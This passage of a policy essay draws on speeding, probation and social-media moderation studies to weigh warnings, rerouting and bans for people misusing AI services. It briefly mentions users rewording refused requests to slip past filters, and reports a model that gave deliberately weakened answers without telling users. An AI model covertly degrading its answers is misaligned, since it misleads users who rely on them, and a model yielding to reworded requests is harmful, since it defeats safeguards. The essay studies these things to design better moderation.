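However, the severity of a fine does have some effect on drivers. Dušek and Traxler cite research by Goncalves and Mello, who found that drivers given a more lenient fine were more likely to reoffend.

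Data from the same cameras also provide some evidence that prompt penalties deter more. In an earlier paper, Dušek and Traxler (2015) found that a ticket had more than twice the effect if it arrived within a month of the offence.

### Points and lost licences in Germany

Germany's system of demerit points resembles an AI provider's strike system. Until May 2014, each serious offence added points to a driver's record, and a driver who reached 18 points lost their licence permanently. Two years without an offence erased all the points, but a new offence restarted the two-year period. The 2014 reform gave each offence its own expiry period, depending on how serious it was.

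Gehrsitz studied a little-known rule that operated alongside the points. Drivers who committed a second major speeding offence within 365 days of the first penalty taking legal effect were supposed to lose their licences for a month, while those who did so even a day later were supposed to keep them. In practice, about three quarters of the drivers inside the period lost their licences, compared with 1.7% of those outside it.

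Among 31,400 drivers, the suspension reduced the chance of another offence within a year by about 5 percentage points, or 20%. Gehrsitz followed suspended drivers for an extra month to make up for their time off the road. The effect was about as large after 15 months, so incapacitation is an unlikely explanation. The suspension did not change the penalties for future offences.

Men responded to the penalty and women apparently did not, though the estimate for women was less precise because few of them received it. The effect looked somewhat larger for drivers with fewer earlier offences, but that difference could be due to chance.

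Few drivers seem to have known about the rule. If they had, some would have driven carefully until day 366, and offences would then have jumped, but Gehrsitz found no such jump. The rule worked by punishing drivers, while the threat of punishment deterred hardly anyone. An AI provider can expect the same of any penalty its users don't know about.

The study does not show whether accumulating points makes people drive more carefully as they approach 18, which is the question that matters most for a system of strikes. Drivers on both sides of the cutoff received the same points and fines, so the comparison isolates only the effect of losing a licence for a month.

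### The third strike in California

California's three-strikes law, under which Gary Ewing received 25 years to life for stealing golf clubs, is the most extreme escalation researchers have studied. In 2007, the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people with two strikes to similar people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser crime. Those with two strikes had 17 to 20% fewer felony arrests after release. Both groups were free at the time, so the difference reflects deterrence rather than incapacitation.

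The result shows that people with long records can respond to severity, but the threatened penalty was enormous and they responded only about as much as German drivers who lost their licences for a month. Tabarrok himself wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Measuring Criminal Spillovers* (2009) that it was less clear whether the law deterred enough crime to be good policy. He and Helland also asked whether it pushed offenders into other states, which would move crime rather than deter it. California's attorney general had welcomed the growing number of parolees leaving the state.

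Other evidence on severe penalties is less encouraging. Hansen cites Lee and McCrary, who found that young people hardly changed their behaviour when they turned 18 and faced much heavier sentences. He also mentions Iyengar's research on how three-strikes laws can lead some people to commit more serious crimes. If any third offence brings the same sentence, an offender has less reason to choose a minor one. A provider that permanently bans users for any third violation creates the same problem, because a user with two strikes risks no more by asking for malware than by asking for a forbidden picture.

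### Swift and modest penalties

HOPE (Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement) takes the opposite approach. Probation lets a convicted person stay out of prison if they obey conditions such as not taking drugs. HOPE combines frequent drug tests with responses to violations that APPAM's *Results from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment Four-Site Randomized Controlled Trial* (2016) describes as swift, certain and modest. A person who fails a test may go to jail immediately, but usually only for a few days.

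Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman evaluated HOPE, a probation programme in Hawaii, in a randomised trial in 2009. Within a year, the police arrested 21% of people on HOPE for a new crime, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. Courts also sentenced the HOPE group to about half as many days of incarceration, so more time in custody cannot explain their lower arrest rate.

The programme spread, and the US government paid for a larger trial. For *Outcome findings from the HOPE demonstration field experiment* (2016), Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,500 people at four sites to HOPE or ordinary probation. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage*, HOPE did not reduce arrests, new convictions or revocations, in which a court ends someone's probation and can send them to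 prison. At two sites, Lattimore and colleagues found more revocations under HOPE.

The results may differ because swift penalties add certainty only where ordinary probation lacks it. In Hawaii, officers had often let many violations pass before asking a judge for a long sentence, so HOPE changed a great deal there. It would change much less where officers already responded to most violations. Frequent testing also finds violations that would otherwise go unnoticed, which could explain the extra revocations even if nobody behaved worse.

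The probationers may also have differed. Lattimore and colleagues think HOPE is unlikely to help broad groups of moderate- to high-risk probationers, but leave open whether it helps some people in those groups. Some of those who failed drug tests may have been too addicted to stop, however quickly the penalty came.

The four-site trial is the better guide to what an organisation can expect if it adopts the model from a description, because a policy that works only under unusually good management is risky to copy. Supporters can blame the results on how the four sites ran the programme, and the researchers warned that their results were not a reason to reject every programme based on swift and certain penalties.

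### Breath tests twice a day

South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety programme has had better results so far. People with repeated drunk-driving offences must take a breath test every morning and evening, and those who fail go to jail immediately for a short time. CrimeSolutions' *South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety Project* summarises a 2013 study by Kilmer and colleagues, who found 12% fewer repeat arrests for drunk driving and 9% fewer arrests for domestic violence. First-time arrests for drunk driving and overall traffic crashes did not fall significantly.

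That pattern suggests that the programme affected the people it tested but did little to deter anyone else. A night in jail prevents only a few offences by itself, so the larger effect probably comes from people staying sober because they know another test is hours away. Maryland Today's *Constant Testing, Instant Punishment Lowers DUI Repeats, UMD Research Shows* reports that Midgette and Kilmer later studied individual participants and found that the programme lowered their risk of returning to jail.

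According to TMCEC's *24/7 Sobriety Monitoring Fact Sheet* (2025), 43,040 people had taken about 13.7 million breath tests in South Dakota by September 2024, with a pass rate of 98.6%. That rate can make the programme look better than it is, because it still leaves an average of four or five unsuccessful tests per person, although a small group may account for most of them. The programme tolerates these lapses by keeping the penalty small. A rule that expelled people after three failures could have removed many of those the programme was helping.

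24/7 Sobriety may work better than HOPE because it is simpler. It targets one kind of behaviour, which a cheap test can detect within hours, whereas HOPE covers several conditions and depends on more people to enforce them. Neither has been tested everywhere, and RAND, which has studied 24/7 Sobriety, called for trials outside South Dakota and in cities.

### People who continue after a penalty

Graduated penalties also sort people by how they respond, since each higher penalty falls on those whom the earlier ones failed to stop. Hahn (2025), in *Certainty as a foundation for justice*, sees this as an advantage of penalties that are certain to be imposed, because they separate people who can be deterred from persistent offenders who need more attention.

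People at the second step may still be deterrable. In Říčany, drivers who got a second ticket had slowed down only a little after the first, but slowed down further after the second. Hansen's drivers with an earlier test responded at least as strongly as the others, perhaps because their next penalty would be heavier or because they had more bad habits to change. These results reasonably support one increase after a first penalty. They are much weaker evidence about a fourth or fifth, since Hansen had only 273 drivers with three or more tests, too few to analyse separately.

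None of these studies compares rising penalties with flat ones for the same people. Researchers know that a penalty can deter crime and that a heavier one sometimes deters slightly more, but they don't know whether raising the penalty with each offense deters more than repeating the first one. A provider can better justify graduated penalties as a way to protect innocent users from a heavy penalty after a single mistake.

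### What carries over to an AI service

A provider can catch crude misuse more reliably than any police force can catch crime. If someone asks plainly for working malware, a monitor can detect the request within seconds, almost every time. The studies suggest that an immediate, modest response should discourage many people who try this casually. When users hide their misuse, however, the chance of detection may be close to zero. A harsher penalty would do little to deter the fraudster described in the earlier sections, who had no reason to expect any penalty.

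A penalty that is certain to be imposed must also be accurate. Washington's police take two breath readings from each driver, and the two readings had a correlation of 0.99 in Hansen's data. A monitor has no comparable way to measure a user's intent, so a provider can automate refusals and requests for clarification, but not suspensions.

Drivers in Říčany changed their behaviour because they learned from a ticket what they had done. Stricter filters that a provider applies quietly can still prevent harm, as taking away a licence does, but they cannot deter a user who doesn't know about them.

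Drivers knew the speed limit but not that the police tolerated another 14 km/h, and they slowed to just under the limit instead of just under the point where tickets began. Similarly, a provider can state its rules clearly but keep secret the score at which its monitors raise a flag.

Severity is the part of deterrence that carries over least well from driving bans to account suspensions. A suspended user may have a new account within minutes, while a German driver who loses a licence can't simply register for another. Suspension also brings little embarrassment, since friends and family rarely hear about a closed account. The threat is more serious for a developer whose product runs on the model, or an employee whose company will hear about the violation. For most people with free accounts, a suspension is likely to reduce reoffending by less than the 20% that Gehrsitz found.

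Misusers can also move to another provider or run a model on their own computer, which is much easier than leaving California. The provider they left would see fewer violations and might wrongly conclude that its penalties had deterred misuse.

The evidence is most relevant to users who, like ordinary speeding drivers, break a rule out of habit or convenience and could easily stop. It is least relevant to someone who wants a single dangerous answer and expects never to return. A provider can stop that person only by refusing the request.

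## What warnings and suspensions do to behaviour online

Studies of online warnings and suspensions are a closer guide for AI providers than studies of drivers or people on probation, but they are still only an analogy, because most of them come from social media, games and pornography sites. Measurements of what AI users do after a warning, a feature limit or a ban are hard to find. The nearest evidence is Kireyev's finding that most people who continue after a refusal ask again.

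### Warnings at the moment of the act

In early 2021, Twitter tested a prompt that asked people to reconsider an offensive reply before posting it. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, randomly divided 219,052 users into two groups. When an algorithm flagged a reply as offensive, users in one group saw the prompt and could send, edit or delete the reply, while users in the other group saw no prompt. Over six weeks, the prompted group posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the other group and just as many replies overall. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

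Most individual prompts failed. Users sent 69% of the replies unchanged, edited 22% and cancelled 9%. In a sample of 100 edited replies, only 37 had become less offensive, and three had become more offensive. In 18, the user had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks, much as some AI users reword a refused request to get it past a filter.

But the prompt also affected what people wrote later. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer prompted users wrote a second offensive reply, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. As people saw more prompts, they became more likely to send their reply unchanged. A provider that shows the same warning after every refusal should expect users to stop reading it.

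Warnings can have a larger effect on people who are about to do something they suspect is wrong. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, tested this with a honeypot, a fake website used to observe the people it attracts. They built a bodybuilding site and advertised "barely legal" pornography on it, as a lawful stand-in for sexual images of children. Of the 419 people who clicked, some went straight to the entrance page and others first saw one of four warnings. Without a warning, 27% turned back, compared with 38% to 52% of those who saw one, depending on the message. The two most effective messages said that police could trace users' internet addresses and that the material might be illegal.

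CrimeSolutions describes a second trial on the same site, in which an advertisement offered free pornography to men who uploaded sexual images of a woman. After a warning that sharing such images of people who look under 18 is a crime, 57% turned back, compared with 40% without the warning. Both trials measured a single decision, so they can't show whether the people who turned back found similar material elsewhere afterwards.

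Pornhub, a large pornography site, has used warnings on a much greater scale. Since February 2021 it has shown a warning to UK users whose searches suggest an interest in sexual images of children. In March 2022 it added a simple chatbot called reThink, which directed these users to an anonymous helpline. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, found that the share of searches triggering a warning fell from about 0.10% in July 2021 to 0.08% in July 2022. It was back up to almost 0.09% in July 2023, when the site had the chatbot switched off for most of the month.

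This pattern suggests the chatbot helped, but the site had also changed the wording of the warning twice in the preceding two months. The researchers had no data from before the first warning, so they couldn't calculate how many searches the warnings had prevented. Few people accepted the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and received 1,656 requests for information about the helpline, or about one for every 1,700 appearances.

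### Threats of suspension

An AI provider's first formal step is often to warn a user that they could lose their account for further misuse. In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues tested a warning of this kind on Twitter in 2020. They waited for Twitter to suspend people who had used hateful language, then selected 4,327 of those people's followers who regularly used such language too. They sent most of these followers a public tweet warning that someone they followed had been suspended and that they could be too. A randomly chosen control group received no tweet.

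In the following week, the share of the warned users' tweets that contained hateful words fell by about 10%, but the researchers found no effect over a month. The warning tweets came from accounts that the researchers had created, each with about 100 followers. Users might have taken a warning from Twitter itself more seriously, but they might also have resented it more, as Yildirim and colleagues point out.

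*Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2021) describes a study that sent Twitter users six versions of a warning. A respectful version, which began "I understand that you have every right to express yourself", reduced hateful language by 15 to 20%. The two versions that stressed the consequences of losing an account were the least effective, and neither had a statistically significant effect on its own. The differences between versions could be due to chance, but they fit the finding from criminology that the severity of a punishment deters less than its certainty.

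Yildirim and colleagues also suggest that the warnings may have made people think about their language without frightening them. If so, a courteous reminder might have much of the effect of a threat. A reminder also does less harm when the monitor has made a mistake, so a provider has good reason to try it first.

### Deletions, strikes and longer suspensions

Facebook's automatic moderation allows a comparison like the one at Washington State's blood-alcohol limits. A classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, so that people saw them only if they changed a setting, and deleted comments that scored above a higher one. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used data on 412 million comments to compare users whose comments scored just above the deletion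 threshold with users whose comments scored just below it.

Facebook warned first-time violators when it deleted their comment, and blocked repeat violators from posting for 24 hours. The researchers excluded those 24 hours from the follow-up. The table shows the average reduction per user caused by a deletion. "Violations" are later comments that Facebook hid or deleted.

| Days of follow-up | Fewer posts and comments, first-time violators | Fewer violations, first-time violators | Fewer violations, repeat violators |
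|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 14 | 5.7 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 21 | 4.0 (not significant) | 0.20 | 0.17 (not significant) |
| 28 | 2.0 (not significant) | 0.19 | 0.28 |

First-time violators just below the threshold averaged 0.23 violations in the first week, so a deletion cut violations by about half. It also reduced posting by about a third, but that effect faded within a month, while the reduction in violations lasted.

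Hiding comments had no significant effect on later violations, possibly because hiding, unlike deletion, didn't come with a warning that told users what they had done. But hiding applied to milder comments than deletion did, so the comparison doesn't prove that the warning made the difference.

Among repeat violators, deletion reduced violations by a similar amount, but this doesn't show that the 24-hour suspension helped. Users received the suspension together with the deletion and the warning, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had no group that received a second warning without a suspension.

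Companies' own figures look much better than this, but they have no control group. YouTube said in 2019 that 94% of people who received a first strike never got a second. Meta, which owns Facebook, said in 2023 that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break its rules again within 60 days. Many of these people would have stopped anyway. In the Facebook study, first-time violators just below the threshold, whose scores did not trigger a deletion, averaged 0.23 further violations that week, so at least 77% of them had none. A similar figure from an AI provider would be weak evidence that its warnings work.

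*In Suspense About Suspensions* reports two field experiments on suspension length on Roblox, an online games platform, with 511,304 users in the first and 262,745 in the second. Longer suspensions reduced reoffending and reports from other users more than shorter ones did. The effect on reoffending faded but lasted at least three weeks. According to Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior*, longer suspensions in the first experiment reduced the reoffence rate by 13% among people with one violation but only 4% among frequent violators.

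This is a problem for a penalty ladder, which gives its longest suspensions to the people who responded least. The first suspension is the one that most often falls on innocent users, so lengthening it would lock more of them out for longer, and a 13% reduction is a modest benefit for that harm. The results better support a moderate first suspension, imposed after a person has confirmed the violation, than a series of increasingly long ones.

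Penalties on social platforms work partly because other people see them or have less bad behaviour to copy. On Facebook, a deletion in a short thread also reduced violations by the other participants. *Effects of suspensions on offences and damage of suspended offenders* (Yokotani and Takano, 2022) examined 12,780 suspensions on Pigg Party, a Japanese service where people chat through avatars, and found that both the suspended users and their peers were less likely to offend afterwards. An AI provider can expect little of this effect on other users, because most conversations with a model are private and users seldom learn that someone else has lost an account.

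### Contacting users before they break a rule

Of these studies, a later experiment on Pigg Party most closely resembles the way an AI provider uses flags. Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi (2025), in *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users*, used a model to predict who was likely to commit or suffer a violation related to sexual grooming. The model used people's contacts and activity, but did not read their messages. Each day for four and a half months in 2022, the system selected up to 200 high-risk users in a treatment group and sent them a message. It also identified similar users in a control group but did not message them. The trial covered more than 24,000 people.

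The message told people, without accusing them of anything, that they used the service in a similar way to people who had been involved in trouble, and it listed three rules, such as not sending pictures of oneself. Among women, violations fell by 22% in the first two weeks and were still down 14% in the ninth to twelfth weeks. Among men, the researchers found no significant effect in any period. The message did not make people use the service less.

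Violations included sending sexual pictures that a predator had asked for, so some of the women who broke the rules were victims. Takano and colleagues think women may have responded to the message because they are more often victims, and men may have ignored it because predators are more often men. If so, the message protected victims but had little effect on predators. Repetition weakened the effect here too. Women who received the message twice still committed fewer violations for four weeks, but those who received it three times showed no significant change.

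An AI provider could send a similar message to someone whose requests have begun to resemble misuse, without recording a strike. The Pigg Party result suggests this might help someone who has drifted towards a forbidden use without thinking much about it. A provider shouldn't treat continued use after the message as proof of bad intent, because the model behind the message only predicted risk, and some of the people it flagged had done nothing wrong.

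AI models could also talk to users about their behaviour. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried this with people whose comments had been removed by moderators of seven large Reddit communities. Of those invited, 12% agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned the 893 participants to a control group or to a conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, two older OpenAI models.

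The first chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment, and many participants became defensive or found the chatbot condescending. A second set of chatbots began with broader questions, such as what makes an online conversation productive. The share of conversations with some hostility fell from 29% to 11%, and the share in which people reflected on their behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. Some participants apologised or promised to do better.

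Over the next four weeks, however, none of the chatbots made a statistically significant difference to how toxic people's comments were or how often moderators removed them. People who had reflected on their behaviour improved no more than people who hadn't. The experiment was small and could have missed a change like the 6.4% that Katsaros and colleagues found with 219,052 users, so the chatbots may have had a slight effect. Still, a provider shouldn't shorten a suspension just because the user has said the right things to a chatbot.

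### Warnings from the state

France has run the best-known scheme of graduated warnings on the internet. Under laws passed in 2009, an agency called HADOPI emailed subscribers when copyright holders traced illegal file-sharing to their connections. After a second detection, the agency sent another email and a registered letter, and after a third, it could refer the case to a prosecutor. A court could then impose a fine and, until 2013, suspend the subscriber's internet access.

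Researchers disagree about whether the scheme worked. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared sales in Apple's iTunes store in France with sales in five other European countries. French sales rose by 22.5% for songs and 25% for albums relative to the other countries. The rise began in the spring of 2009, when the law was in the news but the agency had not yet sent any warnings.

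Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014) surveyed about 2,000 French internet users for *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*. They found that France's graduated response law had not deterred people from illegal file-sharing, and that it had encouraged some of those who knew other pirates to use channels the enforcement agency did not monitor.

Both findings could be true, since some people may have started buying music while others found safer ways to copy it. But something else about France in 2009 could have raised iTunes sales, and people may not describe their own illegal behaviour accurately in a survey. The timing of the sales is the most useful detail for an AI provider because, if the law did cause the rise, publicity about the penalties had an effect before anyone had reached even the first step. Neither study shows that the second or third step deterred anyone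 whom the first had not.

Police have used a similar mixture of publicity and enforcement against websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examined what happened when Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people that these attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones continued to rise. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 of the websites, and attacks fell for about ten weeks. These weren't randomised experiments, so other events may have contributed. But the advertisements reached people who were still looking for a website, some of whom may not have known that hiring an attack was a crime.

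### Careless, curious and determined users

People who misuse a service may be careless, curious or determined. Careless users break a rule out of temper, habit or ignorance. Curious users want to see what happens but haven't committed to anything. Determined users have a purpose that matters more to them than keeping the account. A security student who ignores a rule about scanning other people's networks may be careless, and the fraudster from the earlier sections is determined.

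Most of the measured effects probably come from careless and curious users. In the Twitter experiment by Katsaros and colleagues, 63% of the people wrote only one reply in six weeks that qualified for a prompt. The people in the honeypot trials noticed an advertisement while visiting a bodybuilding site. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could measure the effect of deletion only for comments whose classifier scores were near the threshold for deletion, so their results don't show how someone who posts an unmistakable threat would respond.

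A provider can't identify determined users just by counting violations. Katsaros and colleagues found that people who went on to receive five or more prompts cancelled 11% of their replies at the first one, the same share as people who received only one. Some frequent violators apparently have bad habits that nobody has interrupted. On an AI service, a user with five minor past violations and no warnings may deserve a warning first.

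Continuing after several clear warnings is better evidence of determination. On Pornhub, almost 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one. Forbidden searches became slightly less common towards the end of sessions with up to seven warnings, but not in sessions with eight or more. Scanlan and colleagues identified 5,637 sessions, about 0.25% of those with a warning, in which people seemed unaffected by the warnings and searched mainly for illegal material. These are not counts of people, because a session could last for weeks and one person could have several. Some search terms were also ambiguous, so a single warning may have reached someone who was never looking for anything illegal.

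*Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* reports interviews with people who had offended. Most said they had never seen a warning online. Those who had seen one closed the page, clicked back or ignored it. One remembered messages about illegal images and said, "I carried on." Because the sample included only people who had gone on to offend, it missed anyone whom a warning had stopped, so the interviews can't show how many people ignore warnings.

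Foote and colleagues saw the same difference in their Reddit conversations. People whose earlier comments had been more toxic were much more likely to be hostile to the chatbot, so the approach went better with people who had less need of it.

Users learn different things from an AI provider's warning, depending on their intent. A careless user learns the rule, and a curious one learns that someone has noticed. A fraudster learns that the account is no longer safe and that they need to open another. If the provider already has strong evidence of a planned fraud, a warning may do more harm than good, and the provider should cut off the help before sending one.

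### Moving elsewhere and coming back

Bans have reduced hate speech on the platforms that imposed them, but Yildirim and colleagues note that researchers rarely track what banned users do next. Foote and colleagues cite evidence that punishment can push people into more extreme communities. This may still be an improvement for hate speech, because a smaller community gives the speaker a smaller audience. The same benefit doesn't apply to AI misuse, because someone who wants instructions for an attack needs no audience and can use another model's answer just as well.

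New accounts can also make a penalty look more effective than it is. Most of these studies followed accounts, so a person who continued under a new name would look like someone who had stopped. The problem is smallest for the prompts on Twitter, which carried no penalty and so gave people little reason to open a new account. It is larger for suspensions, because people have more reason to open a second account the longer they are suspended. Some of the 13% reduction on Roblox could therefore come from people who kept breaking the rules under another name.

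A provider that wants to know whether its bans reduce misuse should also count violations on accounts linked to the banned ones. It will still miss people who move to another company or download a model, unless providers compare cases.

AI providers are well placed to run randomised experiments on moderation, which are hard to run on social media. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explain that platforms hesitate to randomise moderation because some harmful posts would then stay up. An AI provider can refuse every dangerous request and randomise only what it tells the user afterwards. One group might see a plain refusal, another a refusal that names the rule, and a third a warning that further violations could lead to a suspension. The provider could then compare how many people in each group tried again over the next three months, and how many innocent users gave up on a legitimate task.

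## Choosing the penalty: matching it to confidence, harm and record

Providers publish parts of their penalty ladders, which are sets of responses ordered from mildest to most severe. Users can see from these what a provider may do, but usually not how it decides which step fits a particular case.

### The published ladders

OpenAI's general penalties, in order of severity, are an account warning, a temporary suspension and permanent closure. OpenAI may warn users for trying to bypass its safeguards as well as for forbidden content, so probing can be a violation even if every request fails. It sets no number of warnings before a closure. On another help page, OpenAI says it usually warns the user or blocks the reply, and bans people for "egregious behavior" only in very limited circumstances.

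OpenAI has a separate set of escalating responses for cybersecurity. It may reroute a suspicious request to a fallback model. If a developer's traffic passes certain thresholds, OpenAI can also withdraw the developer's access to the models it considers most capable of hacking. The withdrawal lasts seven days unless support staff restore access sooner.

Google lists four steps it may take with developers who use its Gemini models. It may first email the developer to understand what they are doing and look for a way to bring it within the rules. It may then limit their usage, suspend their access or, as a last resort for serious violations, end it permanently.

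Anthropic warns users and bans them for repeated violations. It also reroutes flagged messages to a less capable model. Users can turn rerouting off, in which case the conversation pauses instead, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. In October 2026 the company added a rule against repeated, needless cruelty towards its models. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reports that Claude mainly responds by ending the conversation, and that the rule does not mention bans. Ending the conversation is enough for cruelty because it stops the conduct completely, which it would not do for fraud.

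| Ladder | Mildest responses | Temporary restrictions | Permanent response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, general | Blocked reply or warning | Suspension | Account closure |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Rerouting or an error message | Loss of certain models for a user or a whole organisation | Account closure under the general rules |
| Google, Gemini for developers | Email about the use case | Usage limits or suspension | Closure, which can extend to other Google services |
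| Anthropic | Rerouting, ended conversation or warning | Stricter filters, or an organisation on hold | Ban |

Only Google's escalation process starts by asking the user a question. This suits a developer with an unusual product, but a company with hundreds of millions of chat users could not email every user it had doubts about.

### A rule for choosing

Let p be the probability that the user is misusing the model, B the harm that a response averts if they are, and C the harm it does to them if they are innocent. The provider should choose the response with the highest value of

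p × B − (1 − p) × C

Doing nothing has a value of zero. The provider estimates p from the base rate and the user's conduct, as an earlier section explained. The values of B and C below are invented and use a scale where one wrongful warning does 1 unit of harm.

| Response | B | C | Best when p is | Best when p is, if every B is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Below 4.8% | Below 0.5% |
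| Warning | 20 | 1 | 4.8% to 18.4% | 0.5% to 2.2% |
| Rerouting | 60 | 10 | 18.4% to 55.6% | 2.2% to 11.1% |
| Ban | 100 | 60 | Above 55.6% | Above 11.1% |

At a probability of 30%, for example, a warning is worth 5.3, rerouting 11 and a ban −12, so the provider should reroute.

Whether to switch to a heavier response depends on how much more harm it averts and how much more it does than the next lighter one. Moving from rerouting to a ban averts another 40 units of harm if the user is guilty and does another 50 if they are innocent. The ban is therefore worthwhile once 40p exceeds 50(1 − p), which happens when p, the probability of guilt, exceeds 55.6%.

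Having a penalty between a warning and a ban protects innocent people. If this provider could only warn or ban, it would start banning users at a 42.4% probability of guilt, because a warning does too little against someone that likely to be guilty.

### When to skip steps

A provider that always warned first would sometimes give a dangerous user another chance to get what they need. In the table, at a probability of 12%, a warning is the better choice for ordinary misuse, but a ban is better for misuse ten times as harmful. Severe harm can therefore justify skipping lighter penalties even for a first violation.

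However, multiplying every B by ten exaggerates the case for a ban. If the fallback model cannot answer the dangerous question, rerouting averts most of the harm, however severe it is. Suppose a warning averts 200 units, rerouting 950 and a ban 1,000. Rerouting then becomes the best choice at a probability of 1.2%, and a ban at 50%. The provider should therefore skip to a penalty that blocks the dangerous answer, which need not be a ban.

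The severity of an accusation does not make it more likely to be true. In a forum post titled *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a developer wrote that OpenAI had closed his account without warning. He suspected that a monitor had misread his instructions telling a moderation bot to delete sexual content involving children. Nobody has confirmed his story, but the mistake is plausible because such instructions contain the same words as the content they forbid. A reviewer could rule out this mistake in a minute by reading the text.

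### Limits that buy time

The rule above treats each decision as final, but a provider can often restrict an account for a few days while it finds out more. If the probability of misuse is 60%, an immediate ban is worth 36 on the values in the table. The provider could instead reroute the user's requests for a week, learn whether the user is a misuser, and then ban them or lift the limit. If this prevents 90 units of harm from a misuser and does only 2 units of harm to an innocent user, it is worth 53.2. An immediate ban would be better only if the probability of misuse were above 85%.

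Real investigations do not always find the truth, so the advantage of waiting is usually smaller. It disappears if nobody looks at the case during the week.

Courts also restrict people before deciding whether they have done anything wrong. In April 2026 a woman suing OpenAI said that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer order. A provider should also set a review date for its temporary limits, because they can become permanent if nobody revisits them.

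Even a short suspension can harm users. On 5 June 2026 a fault led OpenAI to suspend some accounts by mistake, according to status notices in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026). In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a computer science student who blamed the same fault described losing access to old conversations, including some about debugging code and notes on experiments. A provider can reduce this harm by letting suspended users read their old conversations. Anthropic lets people with personal accounts export their data even after a ban, although it may withhold some of it depending on the violation.

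A limit also does more harm if the user doesn't know about it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard against requests to help develop the most advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the model could give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user, and that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company apologised and switched to visible rerouting, as the software developer Simon Willison recorded. A visible notice tells misusers where the limit lies, but without one, an innocent user may rely on a bad answer and has no reason to ask for a correction.

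### How verification makes a mistake cheaper

Rerouting harms innocent users less when they can easily regain normal access. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber lets people with a legitimate need for security work do this by proving who they are. The model then refuses fewer of their requests.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same request at different levels of access. The user asked for a program that exploits a published software flaw, to check that a repair had worked. For an ordinary user, the model refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for the affected versions. For a verified user, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to test it on, but it refused to run the exploit against a live website. The only model that agreed to do that was a specialised one, which OpenAI offered to a smaller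 group under closer monitoring.

By the end of November 2026, OpenAI was calling the scheme Daybreak and had divided it into two tiers. For users in the Blue tier, some models refuse fewer requests for work such as analysing malware. The Red tier adds specialised models and is normally open only to approved organisations. The strongest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes that caution to fears that the model could make cyberattacks far more powerful in the wrong hands.

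In the invented example, suppose verification cuts the harm of a mistaken rerouting from 10 units to 4. Rerouting then becomes the best response at 7% confidence instead of 18.4%, and a ban becomes the best response only at 58.3%. The provider can intervene earlier and has less reason to ban anyone.

This works only for people who can use the route. Individuals who want Daybreak access must be at least 18, which excludes a 17-year-old who competes in hacking contests. They also need a paid plan, a physical security key and a successful identity check, and the scheme isn't available in every region. Verification can also go wrong. OpenAI removed Blue access from some people because of a fault in its own checks, and told them to apply again without promising to approve them. A provider should therefore base its thresholds on the harm to people who can't verify, unless it knows that a particular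 user can.

Anthropic has similar schemes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The cybersecurity scheme does not yet cover every model, so a user Anthropic has already verified may still face restrictions on a newer one.

### Does the arithmetic punish innocent people?

The rule reroutes a user with a 30% chance of misusing the model, even though that user is probably innocent. Rerouting begins at 18.4%, and at that threshold it affects more than four innocent people for every misuser. If every B is ten times larger, bans begin at 11.1%, and eight of every nine people banned at that threshold would be innocent.

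Scams are a realistic example. OpenAI found that people used its models to detect scams three times more often than to create them, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). If a monitor could recognise text that looked like a scam but couldn't tell who had written it, about a quarter of its flags would be for scammers. Using the values in the table, the provider should reroute all flagged users, even though most would be trying to protect themselves.

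A good answer begins with the earlier distinction between precautions, such as rerouting, and penalties that imply blame. The provider should impose a strike, or a ban for intended harm, only after a reviewer has found against that particular user, whatever the sum comes to. The provider can then use the rule to choose among the responses that the evidence permits. Some misusers will therefore keep their accounts for longer, which is a real drawback, but refusals and rerouting can prevent much of the harm in the meantime.

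The objection still partly holds, because precautions can add up. On the invented values, six wrongful reroutings harm a user as much as one wrongful ban. A security tester might be wrongly rerouted six times in six weeks without anyone at the provider noticing, since each decision looks reasonable by itself. A provider should add up this harm for each user, and treat a series of cleared flags as a reason to exempt the user from that check or help them get verified.

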